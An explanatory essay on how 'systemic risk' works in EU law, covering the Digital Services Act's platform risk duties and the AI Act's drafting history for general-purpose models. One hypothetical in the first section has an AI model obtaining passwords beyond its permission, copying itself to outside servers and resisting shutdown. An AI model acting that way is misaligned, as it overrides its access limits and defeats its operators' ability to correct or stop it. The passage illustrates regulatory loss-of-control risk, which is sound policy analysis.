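# Systemic risk in EU digital law: fundamental rights and catastrophic AI harm in one legal category

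## What the two laws regulate, and the two kinds of concern

Systemic risk is a legal category in two European Union laws. The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to identify and reduce systemic risks in their services, including risks to fundamental rights. The AI Act of 2024 uses the same term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in 2025, includes mass-casualty weapons and loss of human control over AI among the main systemic risks. The category now covers both fundamental rights and catastrophic AI harm, two concerns that developed largely separately, and people who work on them disagree about whether it can serve both.

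### EU law in brief

Both laws are regulations. According to the European Union's *Types of legislation*, every EU country must apply a regulation in full, whereas a directive only sets a goal and leaves each country to write its own law. In *How to read EU legislation?*, Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius find the use of "Act" in short titles somewhat confusing, because the word does not show whether a law is a regulation or a directive. They also distinguish the date a regulation enters into force from the date it applies, because authorities cannot fine anyone before it applies. The Digital Services Act entered into force in November 2022 and applied in general from 17 February 2024. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages.

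A regulation's binding rules are in its numbered articles and annexes. The numbered paragraphs before the articles, called recitals, give the reasons for those rules. Under the *Joint Practical Guide* (2015), the drafting manual shared by the European Union's law-making institutions, recitals may not contain rules, but courts still use them to interpret articles that have more than one possible meaning. Krommendijk and Zuiderveen Borgesius write that when Parliament and Council cannot agree on a controversial point, they sometimes compromise by mentioning it only in a recital. A risk that appears only in a recital may therefore be there because some negotiators wanted it in the law and others did not want it to be binding.

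The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes the text. The European Parliament, which represents citizens, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then have to agree on an identical version. They negotiate mostly in trilogues, closed meetings of negotiators from Parliament, Council and Commission. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025) explains that the rapporteur, the member of Parliament who steers the file, leads Parliament's team, and that the negotiators work from a four-column document with one column for each institution's position and one for the compromise. The EU treaties do not mention these meetings, but the institutions held 973 of them in the 2019–2024 term, and only 118 of 415 legislative files went through without one.

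European Sources Online gives the dates for the AI Act. The Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, which Parliament endorsed in March 2024 and the Council in May. Outsiders can read the two opening positions and the final text, but the negotiations are harder to reconstruct. Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing their content, and in a ruling that Del Monte quotes, an EU court criticised the lack of detailed and uniform minutes. If a phrase was added during the negotiations, there may be no official public record of who proposed it or why.

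The fundamental rights in both laws come from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Charter has six titles (dignity, freedoms, equality, solidarity, citizens' rights and justice) and has had the same legal value as the EU treaties since December 2009, as the European Commission's *Why do we need the Charter?* explains. According to the Library of Congress' *10th Anniversary of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2019), it generally binds only the EU's own institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. It does not normally bind a social network or an AI developer. Much of its practical effect on such companies therefore depends on ordinary legislation, which can turn a right into a duty to check for harm.

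### Whom each law binds

The Digital Services Act covers intermediary services, which carry, store or display what other people post and sell, such as social media and online marketplaces. According to the European Parliament's summary, it applies to any company that offers such a service to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Article 1, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), makes effective protection of Charter rights part of the law's aim. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, have the heaviest duties. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom (CMPF) at the European University Institute lists yearly independent audits and compliance officers among the supporting duties.

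Under Article 2, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces, the AI Act applies along the supply chain, mainly to providers, who put AI systems or general-purpose AI models on the EU market, and deployers, who use AI systems in their work. The European Commission gives the example of a firm that develops a CV-screening tool (the provider) and a bank that uses it (the deployer). The Act also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems. It exempts military, defence and national security systems, as well as research and development before a product reaches the market. This last exemption raises the question of how the Act treats models that do harm before anyone sells them.

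Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the AI Act as essentially product safety legislation, with stricter rules for riskier products. Parliament and Council set separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which apply under different conditions and are left out of the familiar picture of the Act as a pyramid of four risk levels.

| Tier | What triggers it | Examples | Main consequence |
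|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | A use on a list of nine | Social scoring; untargeted scraping of facial images | Ban |
| High-risk systems | An intended use in a listed area, or a safety role in certain products | CV-sorting software; credit scoring | Risk management, data quality, human oversight and a conformity assessment before sale |
| Transparency duties | Interaction with people, or synthetic content | Chatbots; deepfakes | Disclosure |
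| Minimal risk | Any other use | Spam filters; computer games | No or minimal duties |
| General-purpose AI models | The generality of the model | Large generative models | Technical documentation and a copyright policy |
| Models with systemic risk | Capabilities at the level of the most advanced models | The largest general-purpose models | Risk assessment and mitigation, model evaluations, incident reports and cybersecurity |

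The upper four rows classify systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices. The newest, AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, is banned from December 2026. *Risk levels*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives spam filters and product suggestions as examples of the everyday uses in the lowest of these four rows. The lower two rows concern the model itself, regardless of its use. The law presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier once its training compute, the total arithmetic used to train it, exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations.

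Both schemes can apply to a single product. When a software firm builds a recruitment tool on someone else's general-purpose AI model, the model's developer is responsible for the model, the software firm for the high-risk tool, and the employer for how it uses the tool. The duties for high-risk systems were to start on 2 August 2026, but Parliament and Council postponed them when they amended the Act in July 2026, after technical standards came late and the Commission asked for more time.

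### Discrimination at scale, and a model out of control

Suppose a thousand vendors build hiring software on the same general-purpose AI model, and the model gives slightly lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names, though no vendor intended this. Each employer sees only its own shortlist, and rejected applicants learn only that they were rejected. But an applicant marked down by one tool will probably be marked down by other employers' tools too, because the flaw is in the shared model. That makes this more than a thousand separate cases of a bad product. The high-risk rules would make each vendor test its own tool, but no vendor can see the pattern across the whole market.

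Suppose an AI company gives a capable model broad access to its computer systems so that it can write and test software with little supervision. The model obtains passwords it should not have, copies itself to servers outside the company, and keeps pursuing a goal after its operators try to shut it down. This is loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI model. The Commission lists models that "escape human control" among its examples of systemic risk, alongside chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. The use-based tiers hardly cover such a case, because no provider declares escape as its product's intended purpose.

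Both cases concern fundamental rights, since a model that caused mass deaths would deprive people of the right to life, which Article 2 of the Charter protects. The cases differ more in what a company or regulator can find out, and when.

Auditors can measure discrimination. For example, they can send pairs of CVs through a tool, identical except for the name, and compare the scores. But the Commission concedes that it may be difficult to tell whether an opaque system has unfairly disadvantaged someone in a hiring decision. Finding out whether a tool disfavours an ethnic group also usually requires data on ethnicity, which EU data protection law tightly restricts. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, loosens this restriction. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had a narrow permission to process such data to detect and correct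 bias. The amendment extends that permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models. All of these checks depend on having many ordinary cases to measure.

Nobody can study a catastrophic loss of control that way, because the aim is to prevent it from ever happening. The evidence has to come from tests in contained settings, incidents that stop short of the full harm, and arguments about what more capable models would do. All three are open to dispute. A model may behave differently when it has real access, and a long period without disaster is weak reassurance if the next model can do things the last one could not. But a frightening result in an artificial test may overstate the danger outside it.

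The two harms also differ in timing. Harm from biased screening accumulates gradually from the first batch of applications, and correcting the model can stop it but cannot restore the lost jobs. An escape could unfold within hours, and in the worst case no later release could fix the mistake.

A court could in principle identify the victims of discrimination, who often belong to groups that already face it elsewhere. The usual remedies suit them: equality law, complaints, compensation, and the AI Act's right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to a decision with legal effects. The victims of a catastrophe can't be identified beforehand, so nobody can bring a complaint, and compensation afterwards may mean very little. Protection therefore depends almost entirely on precautions such as capability tests, tight security and holding back a release, and a regulator who insists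 on them has to rely on a forecast of harm.

The advocates for these two concerns have often worked apart. People who fight discrimination tend to come from civil rights groups, equality bodies, data protection authorities and law faculties, and they bring documented cases. Concern about loss of control developed largely among computer scientists, security specialists and philosophers, who reason from what future systems might be able to do. Many on the rights side have complained that talk of future catastrophe draws money and political attention away from people whom AI already harms, while many on the other side answer that irreversible harm requires action before there is proof. Some people argue for both concerns, however, and both camps generally want outsiders to be able to test models instead of relying on the company's claims.

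### One definition of risk, and the question it leaves open

The AI Act has a single definition of risk, which combines "the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm" (European Commission, *Article 3*). This definition covers both biased hiring, which has a high probability and moderate severity for each person, and catastrophic loss of control, which has an uncertain and perhaps low probability but extreme severity.

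In a hypothetical example, a biased model wrongly rejects one applicant in 200, and two million people a year pass through tools built on it, so it harms 10,000 people a year. Another model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that harms 100 million people, so the expected number is also 10,000 a year. Hardly anyone would treat these risks as equal, because losing an interview is much less serious than losing a life. The first rate could also come from an audit, whereas the second would be somebody's judgement. Article 3(2) of the AI Act gives no formula for combining probability with severity, and none of the 68 definitions in Article 3 defines harm. *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* addresses part of this gap by proposing criteria for matching the Act's requirements to how severe and how uncertain a risk is.

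The AI Act lists both kinds of harm together. Article 1, in the copy kept by the Emerging Technology Observatory, names health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Act's definition of a serious incident covers a person's death as well as a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Treating both as systemic risk is harder, because that category carries specific duties. A company must search for the risks in it, measure them in some way and reduce them, and a regulator must be able to tell whether the company has done so.

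Under the *Joint Practical Guide*, the EU's drafting manual, identical terms must not express different concepts, whether within one law or across laws in the same field. Yet CMPF finds that the Digital Services Act leaves systemic risk undefined and ties it to harms such as damage to media diversity and public debate, while the AI Act defines it technically, in terms of model capabilities. Either both laws rely on a common idea of systemic risk, or they share little more than the term.

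Several kinds of evidence bear on whether one category can serve both concerns, and their strength varies across the parts of that question. The articles and recitals settle what the category can legally include, but not what companies will do about it. Drafting records and letters from participants can show what people wanted the term to cover, although the closed stages left gaps and the letters come from interested parties. Legal and philosophical scholarship tests whether the concept is coherent, while literature reviews and expert surveys show whether researchers use the word "systemic" for the same things. The compliance documents that platforms and AI companies write are closer to practice, but each company is describing its own conduct. Enforcement would be the best evidence because it shows which risks a regulator will act on, but the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose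 AI models date only from August 2026.

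## How the Digital Services Act brought systemic risk from banking to platforms

Systemic risk entered EU law as a financial term. After the 2008 financial crisis, the European Parliament and the Council created the European Systemic Risk Board, a body of central bankers and supervisors that monitors the financial system as a whole. *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation* (Palumbo, 2026) describes the Board's founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010), as the first EU legal framework to contain the concept. According to the regulation's recitals, lawmakers wanted the Board because supervisors had failed to stop excessive risks from building up across the financial system, and the authorities that shared responsibility for the whole system had no reliable way to turn warnings into action.

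Article 2 defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. It defines the financial system as all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures. The harm therefore begins with a breakdown inside this system, which then causes people outside it to lose jobs or credit. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, damage to the economy of a single member state is enough under the amended wording.

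The recitals refer to contagion and list three criteria for judging how much an institution matters: its size, how easily others could take over its services, and how closely it is linked to the rest of the system. Suppose a bank handles card payments for a third of a country's shops and owes money to twenty other banks. If it fails, those banks do not get their money back, and some of them may stop lending. The shops cannot take cards because no other firm can step in at short notice. Some of the banks and shops then fail to pay their own creditors, and the losses spread. A small savings bank could ruin all its depositors without posing much systemic risk if few others depended on it.

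The Board assesses these risks itself, from a broad set of economic and financial data. It can issue warnings and recommendations, and recipients of a recommendation must act on it or justify not acting. Supervisors knew which system they had to protect, but systemic risk was still not easy to measure. Palumbo notes that defining it for financial supervision proved very complicated, and the recitals cite a report in which the International Monetary Fund and two other bodies warned that assessments would vary with the economic environment.

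### What lawmakers kept and what they dropped

Recitals 76 to 83 of the Digital Services Act, which explain the systemic risks that platforms must assess, do not mention banks. The link to finance is an inference from the shared term and some similar reasoning. For example, the impact assessment that the Commission published with its proposal, as quoted by Palumbo, describes very large platforms as "de facto public spaces" with a "systemic role for millions of citizens and businesses". This resembles the argument for supervising large banks more closely because their problems affect the many people who depend on them.

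Size is the clearest element that lawmakers kept from banking regulation. Under Recital 76, in the text published by the Council of the European Union, a platform's systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact once its users make up a significant share of the EU population. The threshold of 45 million monthly users equals 10% of that population, and the Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% or more. People count as users even if they only view content and have no account. The Commission designates platforms that reach the threshold, and the heavier duties start four months after it notifies the company. According to European Sources Online, the Commission adopted the first designations on 25 April 2023.

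Lawmakers also kept the principle that the largest firms need stricter supervision. Under Recital 76, the largest platforms should bear "the highest standard of due diligence obligations", and the Commission supervises these duties directly.

Size was only one of three criteria for banks. The threshold for platforms leaves out the other two, which are how hard a firm would be to replace and how many others rely on it. A clothing marketplace and a video platform both meet it at 45 million users, although harm would spread through them in very different ways.

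EU financial law defined systemic risk and, in 2010, described the financial system. The Digital Services Act does not define systemic risk or describe the system at risk, so a reader can take the "system" to be the platform's own technology or something in society, such as public debate.

A bank endangers others mainly when it can no longer do its job, but a platform can cause harm while working exactly as its owners intended. Recital 79 of the Digital Services Act connects the societal concerns to design choices that serve advertising-driven business models. The Act also requires each very large platform to assess the risks it creates, whereas in finance a public board assesses systemic risk.

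### From the yearly assessment to the Commission

Article 34 requires a very large platform to assess systemic risks in the EU that come from the design or functioning of its service, including its algorithms, or from the way people use it. It must finish the first assessment by the day the duties begin to apply. It must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Every assessment must cover four groups of risk.

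| Risk under Article 34(1) | Examples in Recitals 80 to 83 |
|---|---|
| Spread of illegal content | Child sexual abuse material; illegal hate speech; sale of dangerous or counterfeit goods |
| Negative effects on fundamental rights | False complaints meant to silence a speaker; interfaces that exploit children's inexperience |
| Negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security | None |
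| Negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being | Coordinated health disinformation; designs that may encourage addiction |

An assessment must include the four groups, but the duty covers "any systemic risks". The groups also overlap. For example, online abuse that drives a woman out of politics may be illegal, violate her rights, damage public debate and count as gender-based violence.

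Suppose a video platform discovers that 14-year-old girls who watch one dieting video soon get dozens more. The videos are lawful, but under Recital 84 platforms should also consider lawful content that contributes to a systemic risk. Under Article 34(2), the company must examine whether its recommender system, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising or data practices make the problem worse. It must also check for deliberate manipulation, such as fake accounts that promote the videos, and for differences between countries and languages.

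The company then assesses the severity and probability of the risk, as Article 34 requires. Recital 79 adds criteria such as whether the harm could affect many people, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. An eating disorder can last for years, so the risk could be significant even if only a small share of viewers develop one. Recital 90 also encourages platforms to test their assumptions with the people most affected, in this case teenage girls.

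Article 35 (its opening is reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 35 DSA*) then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures". The company could change its recommendations, stop paying advertising revenue for certain videos, or adapt its terms. It must give particular consideration to how these measures affect fundamental rights. If it blocked every video about eating, for example, it would also silence people who describe their recovery. Fundamental rights are therefore both something the service may damage and a limit on how the company repairs the damage. Palumbo finds no indication that a platform must mitigate every risk it identifies. The platform chooses which risks to mitigate, under the Commission's supervision.

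Independent auditors check the companies' work. Recital 92 gives them access to the relevant data and premises, including data on algorithms, and bars fees that depend on the result. Their opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative, and they must explain any part on which they could not reach a conclusion. Their report goes to the Commission, to the national regulator where the company is established, and to the European Board for Digital Services, which advises on how the Act works in practice. Because the law does not define a systemic risk, it is much harder for an auditor to establish whether a company missed one than to confirm that it carried out an assessment.

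That leaves much to the Commission's judgement. Tech Policy Press' *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning* notes that the Commission, unlike the national regulators that apply the Act, is not an independent body, and warns that political factors may influence its assessments. This objection is strongest for civic discourse and elections, where the recitals offer the least guidance and the Commission has its own political interests.

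### When a risk to a right becomes systemic

Earlier EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, already required companies to assess risks to rights. In Palumbo's account, lawmakers first applied the idea of systemic risk to fundamental rights and democracy in 2022. Article 34 names human dignity, private and family life, data protection, freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, the rights of the child, and consumer protection, but the list is open, so the other Charter rights count too.

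The list of rights seems to have grown during the negotiations. Sullivan and Pielemeier (2023), in *Unpacking “Systemic Risk” Under the EU’s Digital Service Act*, report that the text first focused on privacy and freedom of expression, and that negotiators then added rights that particular interest groups had proposed. By the end, the text came close to a general human rights impact assessment. Their account summarises a workshop discussion and does not quote the successive drafts, so it is weak evidence of who added which right. If the account is correct, the order of the list reflects lobbying as much as any theory of which rights platforms threaten most.

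The banking concept of systemic risk is hard to apply to rights because a right belongs to a person. Suppose a platform wrongly deletes a journalist's post about corruption. This interferes with her freedom of expression whether or not it happens to anyone else. In banking, a depositor's loss mattered to the Systemic Risk Board because of what it might set off. If platforms treated the journalist the same way, her loss would matter only as part of something larger, which is an odd way to treat a right. Yet if every wrongful deletion were a systemic risk, a platform that makes millions of decisions about posts would find systemic risks everywhere, and the term would no longer help it set priorities.

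More facts about the deletion could settle the matter. If an automated filter misreads her language, everyone who writes in it faces the same error, and the risk comes from a system. If other journalists hear of the deletion and stop covering corruption on the platform, even readers who never had a post removed know less about their government. The risk is then to the system through which people inform each other. Palumbo argues that "systemic risk" covers both cases, although he accepts that other readings remain plausible.

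The companies that had to apply the term could not agree on its meaning either. In May 2023, Sullivan and Pielemeier, the heads of the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership and the Global Network Initiative, brought their member companies together with academics and civil society groups. The companies present ran 11 of the 17 platforms and both search engines that the Commission had designated, and their first risk assessments were due about three months later. Some participants thought a risk was systemic if it affected a system, while others thought it was systemic if a system caused it or made it worse.

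More than a year later, it was still unclear which risks counted as systemic. For *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024), AlgorithmWatch collected more than 30 real cases, picked out seven as grey areas, and asked outside experts to argue for and against calling them systemic. Griffin (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to the values the DSA is meant to protect, which she describes as vaguely defined and contestable. On that view, a better definition of "systemic" would solve only part of the problem, because people would still disagree about what counts as damage to civic discourse.

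### More severe content, smaller audience

The European Commission's *Digital Services Act* (2023), an independent study of Russian disinformation published that August, tested how Articles 34 and 35 of the Act might apply to a real campaign. The researchers worked with Reset, which had monitored pro-Kremlin accounts since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They analysed almost 7 million items from more than 2,200 accounts on six platforms. The study is not binding. The Commission's announcement, *Digital Services Act study* (2023), described it as one of many sources officials could consider when reading platforms' assessments.

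The method has two steps. Researchers first judge how dangerous a type of content is, using criteria adapted from the Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance on when speech amounts to incitement. They consider the context, the speaker's position and intent, the content and its form, the audience, and how likely or imminent harm is. They then measure how far the content spreads, for example by looking at views, shares and the role of recommendation algorithms.

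Neither step alone decides whether content counts as a systemic risk. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needs to qualify. The researchers concluded that a small audience is enough for posts as extreme as one in their study, a Telegram post that told readers to castrate Ukrainians and shoot them in the head.

The study contains no formula, but a hypothetical one can illustrate the rule. In this example, a regulator gives each post a severity score, multiplies it by the number of people who see the post, and treats any result of 10 million or more as systemic.

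- **Illustration A.** A post falsely claims that a city will fine people for speaking foreign languages on buses. It gets a score of 1, so it needs 10 million viewers.
- **Illustration B.** A post gives the home addresses of 40 local councillors and urges readers to kill them. It gets a score of 1,000, so it needs 10,000 viewers.

If each post reaches 50,000 people, the bus rumour scores 50,000, far below the line, and the death threat scores 50 million, five times the line. But if the regulator had rated the threat's severity at 100, the result would be 5 million, and the same post would fall below the line. The outcome depends heavily on this severity rating, which nobody can get from a dataset. The researchers accept that their qualitative step cannot measure harm in absolute terms, and expect benchmarks to develop as people compare more cases.

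Audience size is also an imperfect proxy for the number of victims. In the second illustration, 40 people are in danger, and a single reader could be enough to kill one of them. A real case in the study is similar. Project Nemesis, a pro-Kremlin operation whose Telegram channel had more than 50,000 subscribers, published the addresses, telephone numbers and passport numbers of hundreds of people fighting for Ukraine. The people at risk were those listed, most of whom may never have seen the channel.

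Another problem is that the method counts reach twice, once as a factor in judging severity and again in the measurements, so a widely followed account can look more dangerous partly because it is widely followed. The researchers also treated anything the accounts published as a potential cause of systemic risk, because the accounts belonged to or supported a government at war. Judging posts by their source helps detect a coordinated campaign, but it can also bring lawful and fairly mild posts within the scope of mitigation, which is why the study worries defenders of free expression.

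Kremlin-backed accounts that remained accessible in the EU had at least 165 million subscribers, and users viewed their content at least 16 billion times. These figures measure reach, but they do not show how many people changed their minds, stopped speaking or came to harm, because effects outside the platforms were beyond the paper's scope.

Even so, rare but extreme harm can already be a systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. A type of post that seldom appears and reaches few people can qualify if its consequences are grave enough. The study applied the same reasoning to mitigation, concluding that a platform may need strong measures even when few people are likely to be affected, if serious consequences are very probable.

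The study's method starts with content or behaviour observed on a platform, so it is harder to apply to a catastrophe that has never happened. Article 34 is wider, because it covers "foreseeable" as well as actual effects on rights, public security and health, and it requires platforms to weigh probability together with severity. A very unlikely disaster could therefore fall within it. Recital 91 also provides for crises such as armed conflicts, terrorism and pandemics, in which the Commission can require platforms to take urgent measures if the Board for Digital Services recommends it.

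The first official overview of systemic risks focused on more common harms. The Board for Digital Services published it in 2025, about a year after platforms released their first assessments (Scott 2025, *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). Its stated aim was to describe "the most prominent and recurrent risks" (quoted in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, 2026), which excludes harms nobody has yet seen. The examples in *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks*, a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, include child sexual abuse material, counterfeit toys and the addictive nature of social media, all of which regulators can already find on platforms.

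## How the term entered the AI Act: the drafting record, 2021 to 2024

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI by use and had no category for systemic risk. Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) reports that the Commission expected the high-risk rules to reach no more than 5% to 15% of AI applications. Companies that supplied a model for someone else's product appeared only in a recital, under which they should cooperate with the firms that made and used the product. Kutterer thinks officials had in mind models trained for one task, such as classifying images. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* also finds that the proposal did not precisely address foundation models, a common name for general-purpose AI models such as GPT-4.

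### From rules for uses to rules for models

The Council's presidency rotates among governments every six months, and successive presidencies treated these models differently. In November 2021, the Slovenian presidency explicitly excluded general-purpose AI. The French presidency drafted a new title of the Act for it in 2022. That December, under the Czech presidency, the Council compromised by proposing to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that people could use for high-risk purposes, and to have the Commission work out the details later. Kutterer writes that this avoided a clash between governments whose views were diverging.

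The Council's text still regulated the risks of particular uses. A provider could avoid its obligations simply by forbidding customers to use its model for screening job applicants or any other high-risk purpose.

OpenAI had launched ChatGPT a few days before the Council adopted this position, and the service passed 100 million users by January. Parliament was moving more slowly, so it had time to react. Its position of June 2023 covered every foundation model, whatever its size or purpose. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. The list could cover catastrophic harm, since a model that escaped human control would threaten health and safety. Parliament did not, however, create a separate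 tier for the most capable models.

Rights advocates and AI-safety groups both wanted the Act to cover general-purpose models. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of large technology companies, joined other researchers in arguing against excluding general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, lobbied for the same coverage. The two camps agreed on who should have duties, but much less on which harms should take priority. Kutterer describes a "fierce debate" on that question that year.

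None of this establishes who first proposed the term "systemic risk" for AI models. Kutterer writes that the Commission guided the eventual deal, but its proposals were not public.

### What the Spanish presidency took from platform law

Spain chaired the Council in the second half of 2023. On 17 October it sent the other governments a note with ideas for a compromise with Parliament (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). The Council has since published this note and some later ones, so outsiders can follow this stage better than most trilogues. The notes record what the presidency proposed, but not what negotiators said to each other.

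The October plan had three groups of duties:

- All foundation models would need documentation and evaluation.
- "Very capable" models would also need systemic risk assessment, and outside experts would have to test them for weaknesses, a practice called red-teaming.
- Similar duties would apply to general-purpose AI systems with very large numbers of users, even if the underlying model was less advanced.

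The note's examples of systemic risk were a risk to life or public health at large, and damage to democratic processes through massive disinformation. The note therefore already placed mass casualties and harm to democracy in one category, but its examples did not include discrimination or loss of control.

Some of the borrowing from the Digital Services Act is explicit. The presidency wanted a register of approved "red-testers", modelled on that Act's trusted flaggers, whose reports of illegal content must get priority from platforms. It also wanted the new AI Office inside the Commission, where the Office could share expertise with the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which helps enforce the Digital Services Act. The proposed threshold for widely used systems, 45 million registered end users, uses the same number that defines a very large platform. The note gives no source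 for the number, but the match seems unlikely to be a coincidence.

The presidency's draft of late November included neither the register nor the 45 million threshold. The broader arrangement lasted, with basic duties for all providers, additional duties for those with the most advanced models, and central supervision by the Commission. Kutterer compares the two levels of duties with those for platforms under the Digital Services Act. The comparison is her own, but it fits the explicit references in the October note.

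An AI provider can try to persuade the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk before resorting to court, whereas a platform that disputes its designation under the Digital Services Act has to go to court. Kutterer compares the AI Act's procedure to that of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for dominant platforms.

The November draft also contained recitals on how the AI Act and the Digital Services Act would apply together. If a very large platform built a model into its service, the platform's existing duties would apply, and regulators would presume that it had met the matching duties in the AI Act. The presumption would fail if the model created significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act did not cover. Palumbo reads the same rule, in Recital 118 of the final Act, as recognition that the two sets of risks can overlap. The drafters therefore saw a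 connection between the two laws' uses of the term. Kutterer worries that the rule seems to assume the platform developed the model itself, when it may have bought it from another company.

### The dispute among governments

The tiered plan met opposition within weeks. On 7 November the presidency proposed giving the Commission exclusive powers to investigate and enforce certain duties for foundation models, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Two days later, at a meeting of a technical committee of the Council, some participants objected to any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. IAPP's *EU reaches deal on world's first comprehensive AI regulation* describes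 a walk-out after member states asked to exempt these models.

France led the opposition. It wanted "regulated self-regulation", and Germany and Italy backed it in an unofficial position paper, according to Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue*. Governments met again on 23 November to try to resolve the dispute, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* had announced. Four days later, Parliament and Council negotiators made no progress on foundation models at another technical meeting, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

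On 28 November, the presidency sent governments a full draft, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which had the same title as the October note. The presidency kept the stricter tier but assured governments that the text contained "only very limited obligations". Providers could prove compliance by following a code of practice approved by the Commission. Otherwise, they would have to prove it some other way.

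The October note proposed a voluntary code for very capable models weeks before the November clash, so French, German and Italian pressure does not explain where the idea came from. The codes may still have become more important as a concession to the three governments.

The final trilogue began on 6 December, and negotiators settled the rules for general-purpose AI in its first 22 hours. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. That is fair for binding duties, which codes did not replace, but Parliament did less well on its longer list of risks. In January 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) told governments that the Act's statement of purpose included democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection, but that later references to the risks the Act addresses mentioned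 only health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Council had wanted. The recital on systemic risk in the same text nevertheless includes harm to democratic processes.

### The definition gains fundamental rights and changes a word

The definition of systemic risk changed quickly in the last days of negotiation. The draft of 28 November defined it as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models that could seriously harm "products, capital and services and the society as a whole". The examples were national security, public policy and public health. The definition did not mention fundamental rights, although a rights violation could have counted as harm to society.

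By 7 December, according to Kutterer, the definition named fundamental rights as a protected interest, along with public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. It covered negative effects that were already happening as well as those that people could reasonably foresee. This is much closer to the wording of Article 34 of the Digital Services Act. Kutterer worked from a compromise text of that date, which the news outlet Contexte had leaked.

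Parliament most likely added the words. It had demanded protection of fundamental rights in June, and Kutterer finds that much of the deal's substance came from Parliament's position. But governments could have added them instead, and the published drafts do not show who did.

The connection between market reach and harm also changed. In Kutterer's version, a systemic risk has a significant impact on the internal market because of its reach *and* has negative effects on one of the listed interests. In the final definition, as Palumbo paraphrases it, the significant impact on the Union market can result from the risk's reach *or* from those negative effects. Under the earlier wording, the provider of a model with only 200 customers could have argued that its reach was too small to pose a systemic risk, even if the model could help one of them design a dangerous pathogen. That argument is much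 weaker under the final wording.

Kutterer does not put her version in quotation marks, so the evidence for "and" depends on how accurately she reproduced the leaked text. But most of her sentence closely matches the final definition, which suggests that she stayed close to the leaked wording.

Negotiators and lawyer-linguists had at least two opportunities to change the word after the political deal. In January 2024, negotiators did further technical work to bring the recitals into line with the agreed articles. Lawyer-linguists, who check the legal wording of EU laws in every official language, had yet to revise the text. The Council's January summary of the compromise does not discuss the definition of systemic risk. The change may have been meant to widen the definition or to correct careless drafting.

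A related rule makes the second explanation plausible. Under the January text, a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities *or* a significant impact on the market due to its reach. Capability and reach were already alternative grounds for classifying a model in the November draft. An "or" in the definition of systemic risk fits that rule better, though this explanation is a guess.

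### Where the compute threshold came from

Lawmakers also needed a way to tell which models belonged in the stricter tier. The October note said that no tools yet existed to predict or measure what very capable models could do, so researchers used training compute as a stand-in. It suggested a threshold based on the strongest models expected in 2024 and 2025. It also said that the calculations came from very recent research that covered only large language models. Other possible measures were the amount of training data and the number of high-risk applications built on a model.

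Kutterer, citing work by the non-profit The Future Society, reports that the thresholds debated ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 floating-point operations. The lowest would have covered a very large number of models, and the highest only the biggest training runs. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, would reach 10^21 operations in 250 seconds, 10^25 in about 29 days and 10^26 in about 290 days.

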